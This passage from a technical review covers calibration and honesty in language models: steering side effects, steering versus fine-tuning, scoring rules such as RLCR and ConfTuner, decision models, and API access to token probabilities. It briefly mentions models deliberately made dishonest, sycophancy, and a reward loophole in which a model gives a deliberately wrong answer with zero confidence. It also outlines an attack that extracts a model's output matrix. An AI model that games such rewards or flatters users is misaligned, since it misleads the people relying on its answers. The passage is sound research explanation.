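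Ding and colleagues also give pass-or-fail verdicts for a task on refusing requests. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the control test. CAA passed the general ability test on all four models, while ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed the robustness test. A method can raise accuracy substantially and still fail the control test, because it has to meet all of the thresholds for final level, improvement and stability. On Llama 2 7B, for example, CAA raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 78% and ITI raised it to 82%, but both failed.

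### Side effects on other behaviour

Ong and colleagues measured side effects most broadly. They listed 67 behaviours, including correcting misconceptions, keeping claims within the evidence and asking clarifying questions, and built a steering vector for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. The researchers applied these vectors at several strengths and had another language model rate every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

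For each steered behaviour, roughly 22 to 33 of the possible side effects (33% to 50%) were statistically significant. The median significant effect changed a rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths. Steering in random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the hidden states doesn't by itself explain the effects. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse.

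Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Steering a model to admit doubt more often could therefore make its advice less complete.

A common precaution against side effects is to check whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. The best version of this check explained only 23% of the variation in side effects, partly because similarity is symmetric, whereas the effects of steering two behaviours on each other often aren't. Ong and colleagues instead predicted how a change would pass through the later layers and alter the readings of probes for other behaviours. For the largest predicted effects, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time.

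Two language models agreed closely on the ratings, but one human rater's agreement with the main judge met Ong and colleagues' own standard on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The claim that side effects are widespread seems well supported, but the size of any particular effect is less certain.

Steering can also make confidence scores less reliable. A token-probability score calibrated on the unsteered model may no longer be calibrated after steering, and a probe that reads a layer after the steered one receives hidden states unlike those it was trained on. Anyone who combines these methods should calibrate the scores on the steered model.

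### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A system prompt that asks for honesty is easy to write and can also be used with closed models. Panickssery and colleagues compared such prompts with contrastive activation addition (CAA) on Llama 2 13B. For each unwanted behaviour, the table gives the average probability, over 50 questions, of the answer that showed it.

| Method | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
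|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Prompt against the behaviour | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Steering against the behaviour | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Steering did slightly better than the prompt, and combining the two added almost nothing. But adding the sycophancy vector also lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, so the vector can't have worked quite as intended. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

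Fine-tuning on the same multiple-choice questions worked on held-out questions of that kind. But for sycophancy in Llama 2 7B, its effect didn't extend to free-form answers, whereas steering affected both multiple-choice and free-form answers. Steering took under five minutes to prepare on one GPU and fine-tuning took ten minutes on two, though neither is much of an obstacle with models of this size.

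Later evidence favours fine-tuning. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, November 2025) compared honesty methods in five settings, using models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. It found that simple approaches worked best. General fine-tuning for honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%.

Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found steering only weakly effective at eliciting honesty, and fine-tuning more effective. They report that steering reduced dishonest answers on MASK by 15% in that work and by 60% in their own, and they credit much of the difference to better training examples and a careful choice of layer. But their experiments mainly compare steering methods with one another. A fair comparison with fine-tuning would use the same 50 scenarios and put the same effort into choosing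 its settings.

One advantage of steering is that a user can change its strength, or turn it off, for each question. This could be useful when a system needs to be cautious about medicines but not about film titles. Fine-tuning currently seems better for a permanent change across all answers. A good prompt is the sensible baseline for both methods.

### A fact the model has and one it lacks

The sycophantic model in the antibiotics example gives the right answer until the user seems to believe the wrong one. With the user's remark in the prompt, the logits are 4 for "Yes" and 3 for "No", which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If steering against sycophancy raises the logit for "No" by 2, the probabilities swap. The model already had the information it needed to answer correctly, and steering reduced the influence of the user's remark.

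Now suppose someone asks the same model for the year of the obscure treaty, and it splits its probability among 1415 (0.45), 1416 (0.35) and 1414 (0.20). The right answer is 1416, but nothing in the model's weights connects that year to the treaty more strongly than the other two. A steering vector can't supply the connection, because it comes from examples that never mentioned the treaty and is the same for every question.

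The arithmetic is easiest to see at the end of the model. If the software adds αv just before the step that produces the logits, and u_i is the row of the output matrix for token i, then, ignoring the rescaling, the logit of that token changes by

Δz_i = α(u_i·v)

This change is the same for every question, so it might favour "No" or "1416" everywhere but can't favour each answer only where it is right. Steering at an earlier layer is more flexible because the later layers combine the vector with what the model has computed from the question. Any information about the treaty must still come from the model. IDEEA has the same limit, since it only chooses among a few directions for each head.

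Steering could still improve the answer about the treaty, without teaching the model anything new, by making it say that it doesn't know or by lowering the confidence it states. If the probability of "I don't know" rose to 0.8 and the three years kept their relative probabilities, the chance of a wrong year would fall from 0.65 to 0.13, and the chance of the right year would fall from 0.35 to 0.07.

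Many facts fall between these two cases, such as those a model usually gets right but misses when the preamble changes. Steering might recover some of these answers, but the direct evidence so far is modest. When Ying and colleagues added truth directions to a Llama model, the odds of a right answer changed by only a few percent, and sometimes fell.

If a model has learned a misconception, steering it towards honesty could make its answers worse, because it might state the misconception more plainly. Correcting the misconception requires new information, which could come from a reliable document in the prompt, further training or a model that has learned the right answer. A larger model is more likely to have learned it, and steering can't add that knowledge to a smaller model that lacks it.

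## Making stated confidence match the internal signal

A truthfulness probe can give an answer a 40% chance of being right while the model's reply states 95% confidence. The user sees only the 95% unless the reply includes the probe's estimate. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning could cause this gap by biasing the probabilities a model writes, even if its internal estimates are more accurate. Developers can steer the stated number, train the model to state a better one, or replace the written answer with a component that outputs probabilities.

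### Reading the signal and steering the number

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They prompted the model only to answer a question, sampled 50 answers, and recorded the share that were right. In a separate prompt, they asked the model only to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could answer correctly. They then trained one linear probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence.

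In the pretrained Qwen model, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on held-out questions. The accuracy and confidence directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it.

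A low cosine is weak evidence that two signals are separate, because even random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Ying and colleagues also showed that two probes can have a low cosine and still agree on almost every statement. Removing directions is a more convincing test. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they removed the ten that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The two signals are therefore largely separate, with some overlap. The cosine also depends on how the directions are found. Those found by a difference of means had a cosine of 0.26 at layer 21.

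That figure fell as low as −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, so hidden states linked to higher stated confidence tended to be linked to lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name may be misleading, because the prompt asked for the rating first and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Asking for both tasks in one prompt seems to be enough to cause the effect. Steering confidence under this combined prompt also made the answers less accurate, so their method runs the two tasks separately.

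To build the steering vector, they added notes to the confidence prompt, such as one telling the model to assume it was probably wrong. They then applied contrastive activation addition, comparing the hidden states behind ratings above 75 with those behind ratings below 25 for the same question. A new question then goes through three steps:

1. The accuracy probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and predicts how often the model would get it right. A correction fitted on held-out questions turns this into a target confidence.
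2. The software looks up the steering strength α that produces the target on average. The lookup curve comes from trying strengths between −2 and 2 on validation questions.
3. The model rates its confidence 50 times with this steering applied, and the average is the reported confidence.

On MATH, a benchmark of maths problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 29.3% at a steering strength of α = −0.5, 37.4% at α = −0.25 and 45.3% without steering. If the probe predicts a 33% chance of success, linear interpolation between the two nearest points gives an α of about −0.39.

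The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH. SteerConf is an older method that combines the ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Steering cut the error by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the 4 to 7 that Miao and Ungar give in their summary. Brier scores fell to between 0.021 and 0.035, but these aren't comparable with ordinary Brier scores because they compare the average confidence with the share of 50 answers that were right. An ordinary Brier score compares confidence with a single right or wrong answer, so it averages at least 0.25 on a question that the model gets right half the time.

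The first step already produces a calibrated number, which software could print next to the answer. Steering the model to write roughly the same number takes 50 more generations and can add error. Miao and Ungar don't report the ECE of the probe's own estimate, so their results don't allow a direct comparison between the two approaches. However, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.014 to 0.078 without any steering. Printing the probe's estimate looks like the better choice for someone who only wants a better number in the reply.

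The steering vector transferred fairly well. A vector built only from MATH raised Llama's average stated confidence on trivia questions from 6% to 77% as α rose from −0.75 to 0.75. Qwen's rose only from 53% to 64%. Vectors from pretrained models also worked on their post-trained versions, which matters because people ask those versions for advice. Steering can therefore change stated confidence on other subjects, but the before-and-after calibration errors cover only MATH.

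### Training a model to report its real chances

An alternative is to fine-tune the model to state its confidence more accurately on its own. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its average accuracy on similar questions as the target. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, object that such targets treat all questions in a group as equally hard. Training with a proper scoring rule avoids this because it needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer.

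Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of q affects only the first term on the right, which is lowest when q = p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between q and the outcome, these averages would be 0.42 and 0.30, so training would teach the model to claim certainty.

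Used alone, the Brier penalty has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

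R = c − (q − c)²

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the stated confidence. For any given answer, the best confidence is p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence earns 0.

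The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it would reopen the loophole because its penalty has no upper limit. With a point for correctness, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, honestly reported, would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a similar reward can be built from any bounded proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score.

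They trained Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the pretrained model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards only right answers. The last three columns are averages over six datasets on other subjects.

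| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary RL, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
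| Ordinary RL, second model as classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. But its Brier score on those questions was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.62, so it was only moderately good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Token probability ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better and might have been competitive after recalibration, which Damani and colleagues didn't test. The comparison probably also underestimates probes, because their probes used only the last layer and the best layer is usually earlier.

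RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other six datasets, where it had the best AUROC and the lowest ECE. But its average ECE of 0.21 is still large. When sampled repeatedly on the same question, the model sometimes gave incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 1.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing the analysis. On maths, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.08, but its accuracy outside maths was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

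ConfTuner applies the Brier score without reinforcement learning. After the model has written its answer and the word "Confidence", the method takes its probabilities for the 101 tokens from 0 to 100 and rescales them to sum to one. If π_i is the probability of token i and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

L = Σ_i π_i (y − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.8 and "40" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.68. Swapping the two probabilities would lower it to 0.29, so training shifts probability towards the lower number. Over many questions, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right. This loss depends on the probabilities of all 101 possible numbers at once, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the number the model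 wrote.

Li, Wu and colleagues further trained three post-trained models on HotpotQA. The table gives each model's ECE before and after this training. The figures for unseen datasets are averages across school maths, trivia, multi-step reasoning and popular misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Four unseen datasets, before | Four unseen datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
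| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

Qwen remained badly miscalibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on. The mathematics describes the best possible outcome of training, which a particular model may not reach. Llama's ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia but hardly changed on multi-step reasoning, going from 0.147 to 0.139.

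### A head that outputs probabilities

A developer gives a decision model a description of the situation, a question and a list of allowed answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer instead of writing one. TypeSafe AI presented its closed model Jev as the first of this kind in September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Open decision models appeared within days. On 1 October, Amazon Web Services announced one, which Nonato de Paula (2026) describes in *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* as a small model meant for experiments and local development.

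Strands Decider 2B starts from a small Qwen3.5 model and uses a pointer head to choose among the options. A pointer head typically scores each option by comparing a vector for the question with a vector for that option in the prompt. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The head scores only the options, rather than every token in the vocabulary as an ordinary output layer does. Because the options are part of the input, a developer can change them without retraining. *BranchOne* (Demir, 2026) uses an even simpler design. It runs a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters once for each option, on a text that combines the situation, the question and that option's description, and a small scoring head rates each run.

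A scoring head is similar to a truthfulness probe, since both turn hidden states into a score. The main difference is that developers can train the head and the model together. The model also never writes a separate confidence estimate that could differ from the score.

A trained head is not strictly necessary. In *Build your own decision model*, Tahir (2026) took the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B and kept only the probabilities of five answer letters. The model answered 59% of 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions correctly, but most of its answers had a confidence above 0.9. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3.8 reduced the ECE from about 0.29 to 0.04, based on Tahir's binned results. Since a single temperature can fix much of the overconfidence, a trained head is worth adding only if it improves accuracy, ranking or speed.

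The main public comparison is JevBench, which the website Benchmark Heaven created and runs. The site's *Jev-class models* (2026) gives results for 534 decisions, scored on 20 September 2026. The accuracy column below is a weighted average over four levels of difficulty. The calibration column is the site's own score out of 100, not a Brier score, and higher is better.

| System | Type | Accuracy | Calibration | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
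|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Closed decision model | 90 | 83 | $0.04 |
| SemIf | Open decision model, 4 billion parameters | 86 | 73 | About $0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General language model | 97 | 90 | $0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | General language model | 96 | 97 | $0.59 |

The two general models were more accurate and better calibrated than Jev. Jev still leads the official ranking because speed and cost make up half the score. For advice, where a mistake can cost far more than a fraction of a cent, accuracy and calibration deserve more weight.

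Strands Decider came out after that ranking, and its JevBench results come from Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on it. His October 2026 blog post, *Strands Decider*, reports a count of 168 for the released model and 153 for an alternative built on a different kind of network. He gives no total, so the counts can't be converted into accuracy, and he shows the Brier scores only in a chart without numbers. A larger design, with about 8 billion parameters, beat the released model on both accuracy and Brier score.

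AWS released Strands Decider v2 on 23 November 2026, with five models built on Google's Gemma 4. Faisal reports in *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (2026) that it accepts up to 255 options and reads the whole situation in both directions before scoring them. In AWS's own tests, the average over six public text benchmarks rose from 70.0 to 82.1. AWS also says the confidence scores are better calibrated, but Faisal gives no calibration figures.

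Decision models handle only closed questions. Suppose someone with back pain also has numbness in both legs, and the options are rest, stretching and painkillers. The model's probabilities for these options will add up to one even though the right advice, to seek urgent care, isn't on the list. Adding "none of these" would help only if the model could use it well, but Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that this option sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration.

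The order of the options can also affect a model's answers. On yes-or-no questions about whether an answer was acceptable, one small open model in the JevBench comparison scored 72% with the options in one order and 21% with them reversed. A developer can check for this by running each question in both orders.

### Cost, reach and unfamiliar questions

The main computational burden of steering is repeated sampling. Miao and Ungar's method needs 50 answers to each question used to train its accuracy probe and 50 confidence ratings for every new question. RLCR needs a full training run and thousands of questions with answer keys. After training, its HotpotQA answers averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving out the uncertainty analysis reduced this to 113 tokens but raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

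Training a good decision model takes far more data. AWS used 17.48 million examples for the second version of Strands Decider. But users can download the trained model, and each decision is fast. Brooker measured a median of about 65 milliseconds for the 2-billion-parameter model. Strands Agents' *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (2026) describes how two Amazon engineers used Strands Decider instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a large internal ticketing system. Faisal reports that, according to AWS, this cut the cost of labelling tickets by 98%.

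A decision model suits ticket labelling because the labels are known in advance. People asking for advice usually want an explanation too, and models trained with ConfTuner or RLCR can give one along with their confidence. But both methods train on questions with a clear right answer, so their results don't show that a single confidence score would be meaningful for a page of advice that mixes right and wrong claims.

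A decision model could help by judging each claim after another model has written the text. This is the P(True) method with a model trained for the purpose. But the probability would come from the decision model's hidden states, so it would not reflect any sign of doubt inside the model that wrote the text.

All of these methods are less reliable on unfamiliar questions. RLCR's average ECE was seven times higher outside HotpotQA, and ConfTuner's remained between 0.125 and 0.254. Brooker's alternative network beat Strands Decider on seven of nine other evaluation sets but did clearly worse on JevBench. Good results on a developer's own tests may therefore not carry over to other tests.

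In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) tested Jev on an unfamiliar task, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of 1.0, but only 44% of the time when the probability was between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting one temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third. Someone who deploys a trained or steered model could similarly recalibrate its stated confidence with a small set of labelled questions from the people it will advise.

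## Confidence estimates for closed models

Users of a closed model can't access its hidden states to probe or steer them. Some APIs return token probabilities, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Google began selling probabilities as a separate product. If an API returns only text, a user can ask the model to state its confidence, ask the same question again, or have another model judge the answer.

### Which APIs return token probabilities

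Access to closed models' token probabilities has changed over time. OpenAI's early API for GPT-3 returned them. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar noted in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 did not. GPT-4o-mini later did, so Villani and colleagues could test their entropy score on it.

Several of the newer closed models don't return log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, doesn't support log probabilities, custom temperatures or switching off its reasoning. Support in the GPT-5 models is less clear-cut, as users found by trial and error in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the user J_Kvt reported getting log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply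 on Google's forum says that 3.X models no longer return them.

| Model | Token probabilities through the API |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 models | None; an error message says reasoning models don't support them |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, including requests for the five most probable tokens |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | For the written token; requests for two or more candidates caused a server error in some tests |
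| GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 3.X | None |

The probability of each written token is enough to compute a whole answer's probability or perplexity. Calculating token entropy, first-token confidence, or the probability of "B" divided by the total for all the answer letters also requires the probabilities of alternative tokens. Access to these can change from one week to the next. One user in the thread found that a request for 20 candidates had started to work on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

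The missing token probabilities may matter little for a model that always reasons before it answers. If GPT-6 Astra is like the Qwen3 models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested, the probability of its final answer token would help little in choosing which answers to check.

### Why a company might withhold them

Neither the changelog entry nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, so any account of the companies' motives is inference.

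One plausible motive is to stop people copying the model. A language model gets its logits z by multiplying its last hidden state h, which has d numbers, by its output matrix W:

z = Wh

Every vector of logits therefore lies in a space of d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for example, computes 248,320 logits from 4,096 numbers. Anyone who collected 5,000 of its logit vectors from varied prompts would find at most 4,096 of them linearly independent, and could learn the model's width without seeing its weights. With more algebra, they could also recover W from the same vectors, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

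*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovered the whole output matrix of two small OpenAI models for under $20. Commercial APIs returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but users could also raise the logits of tokens they chose, so they could move any token into the top few and see its probability. The attack reaches only the last layer. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

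Probabilities also help a competitor train a model to imitate the original. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.07, a competitor can get that number in one call from an API that returns probabilities. Estimating it from sampled text, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 650 calls.

The reasons may also be more mundane. Customers might mistake the numbers for the chance that an answer is right, or the software that runs reasoning models might make the numbers awkward to provide.

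### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence works with any model that returns text, and usually adds only a few tokens. A user can ask for one number or for a probability for each option. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses a single prompt to ask models such as GPT Sol and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the probabilities of four possible actions. Stated probabilities needn't add up to one, so the software divides each by their sum. If a model writes 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 1.2 and the first action's probability becomes 0.50.

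*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities for their answers, often with about half the calibration error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), however, found that models were overconfident when they stated their confidence. Most of the stated values in its tests were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five.

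Overconfidence is the easier of these two problems to fix. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and states one of only two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 75 | 83% |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Replacing each stated confidence value with the accuracy of the answers that share it cuts the expected calibration error from 0.135 to zero on these answers. AUROC stays at 0.59, because 15 of the 20 errors are still tied with 75 right answers. A user with labelled questions can therefore calibrate a closed model's stated confidence, but can't rank answers that have the same stated confidence.

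The newer evidence on closed models is mixed. Stated confidence only weakly predicted which claims were false in the long texts that Zhao and colleagues tested, but GPT-5.6 Luna was better calibrated on JevBench than Jev, a model built to return probabilities. The tasks are very different, since models choose among listed options on JevBench, while a page of biography contains dozens of claims not listed in advance.

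### Asking again

Agreement among repeated samples did much better on those long texts, and measures such as discrete semantic entropy need no token probabilities.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate, however. If a model would name Canberra 70% of the time in the long run, the share of Canberra answers in ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, so getting six or eight out of ten would not be unusual. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard error.

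The samples also cost money. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, costs $10 per million output tokens. If an answer and the reasoning before it take 2,000 tokens, ten more samples cost 20 cents. That is a small expense for a question about surgery, but a free service with millions of users couldn't afford it. OpenAI discounts the token rates of some models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, by 30% for users who accept a two-hour completion window and by 40% for those who accept eight hours. The discounts might suit someone checking a report overnight.

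Fixed sampling settings are another obstacle. A user of GPT-6 Astra can't choose a temperature, so agreement between samples depends on the developer's settings, which may produce less variety than a researcher wants. The user can still reword the question each time.

Neither stated confidence nor repeated sampling is dependable against an error that the model makes every time.

### Borrowing an open model's probabilities

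Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tried a different way to estimate confidence when a closed model's probabilities are unavailable. They took GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions and used an open-weight model, such as Llama 2, as a surrogate. The probability that the surrogate assigned to GPT-4's answer served as the confidence estimate.

The surrogate's probability can also be mixed with the closed model's stated confidence:

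confidence = (1 − α) × stated + α × surrogate

Suppose the closed model gives a confidence of 0.90 for each of three answers, and the surrogate gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. With α = 0.1, the mixed scores are 0.89, 0.86 and 0.83. These are still close to 0.90, but they are no longer tied, so a reader can check the lowest-scoring answer first.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on 12 question-answering datasets. Their main measure was the average accuracy as a system answers more and more questions, starting with the ones it is most confident about, so the scores here are not AUROCs. Ordering questions by GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5% on average, about 7 points better than a random order. The surrogate's probabilities beat stated confidence on 9 of the 12, although the surrogate was often a weaker model. The mixture averaged 84.6%.

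A weaker surrogate model can help predict when a stronger closed model is wrong, probably largely because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, as Ashuach and colleagues found with factual questions. The surrogate may also catch errors that the closed model makes every time, as long as the surrogate doesn't make them too.

The method is weak when the closed model has learned a fact that the surrogate hasn't. If GPT-6 Astra gives the right year for an obscure treaty and an 8-billion-parameter surrogate splits its probability among three different years, the surrogate will flag the correct answer as uncertain. This should happen more often as the gap between the two models widens. The 2023 results come from GPT-4 and the open models of its time, and they may not carry over to a current closed model paired with a much smaller open one.

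With free text, a surrogate may also assign a low probability to a sentence only because it would have phrased the sentence differently. P(True) avoids this problem, but it failed on many of the newer open models that Müller and colleagues tested.

### Probabilities as a product

OpenAI released its Decisions API as a public beta on 6 October 2026 and for general use on 22 October. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the API as intended for questions with bounded answers. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three kinds of answer: the probability that a condition is true, a choice among options the developer supplies, and a score on a scale with described levels.

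Willison (2026) describes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* how he sent the API a photograph from a file named "two-pelicans" and asked whether it contained any mammals. The API returned a probability of 0.0 and no text. The service charges 10 cents per million input tokens and nothing for output.

OpenAI returns no token probabilities for its strongest model, but it sells probabilities from a smaller closed model. Developers get one probability per question or option, whereas an open-weight model gives them the distribution over the whole vocabulary and the hidden states. The single probabilities are also far less useful for an attack on the output matrix, which may be why OpenAI is willing to sell them. For a yes-or-no question, though, developers get much the same kind of number as they would from running an open model.

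The Decisions API could also check text from other models. After GPT-6 Astra writes an answer, a program could split it into claims and ask the API whether each one is true. One request can hold up to 400 questions. If an answer and 40 questions about it come to 2,700 tokens, the check costs about 0.03 cents, compared with 20 cents for the ten extra samples from GPT-6.1 Sol. But the probabilities would come from Luna, so Luna would also be a surrogate and would have the same difficulty with facts that only the stronger model has learned.

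Google followed on 11 November with the Gemini Decisions API. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* that the API accepts text, audio, images and video and returns a confidence score with each answer. In Google's own tests, its model beat both Jev and OpenAI's service on seven of nine benchmarks.

### How far to trust the probabilities

Choi and Yu (2026) advertise Google's decisions as "calibrated" in *Gemini Decisions API*. Independent tests of these services mostly measure other things, and those that cover OpenAI's are more informative about discrimination than calibration.

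In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) gave six decision models 100 records of conversations with an apartment-leasing assistant and asked for the probability that each record contained a failure, such as a booking that didn't go through. OpenAI's model was the best at separating the failures from the rest. It was also one of three models that, with a suitable threshold, could catch at least 80% of the failures while at least 80% of the records they flagged were failures. This is a good result for discrimination, though the test was small and covered only one assistant.

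hev mind's *OpenAI makes four* (2026) reports a less favourable result from using the October beta to rank search results. OpenAI's model averaged 0.472 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 0.501 for both Jev and Perplexity's decision model. The post also describes the model's probabilities as too sharp. In one format, on a set of scientific claims, discarding every document with a probability below 0.1 removed 94% of the candidates, including a quarter of the relevant documents.

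These probabilities may still be well calibrated. Each claim came with 30 candidate documents, of which usually only one or two could be relevant. Removing 94% of them discarded about 28 per claim. The discarded documents included a quarter of the relevant ones, but only one or two in every hundred discarded documents were relevant, so probabilities below 0.1 could be accurate for that group. The test does show that a threshold that worked for Jev was wrong for OpenAI's model.

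Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, quotes OpenAI's guide, which advises developers to set thresholds using labelled examples from their application. Levin demonstrates why with Google's model and 20 invented support tickets, 10 of them labelled as billing matters. The model gave a request for last year's financial statements a billing probability of 0.41 and a question about extra users 0.42, so the obvious threshold of 0.5 would miss both. A threshold of 0.35 would catch them and still exclude a question about moving an account to another company, at 0.28. Levin recommends at least 100 to 150 labelled examples of each answer for a real application.

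*Beyond Ranking* (Lin, 2026) provides more direct evidence about Jev, comparing its probabilities with human judgements of whether a passage was relevant to a search. Only 66% of the search-passage pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. A two-parameter correction, fitted on 2,257 pairs from one year's test collection, removed much of the error on another year's. After the correction, Jev had a better Brier score than four older ranking models, mainly because it better separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones.

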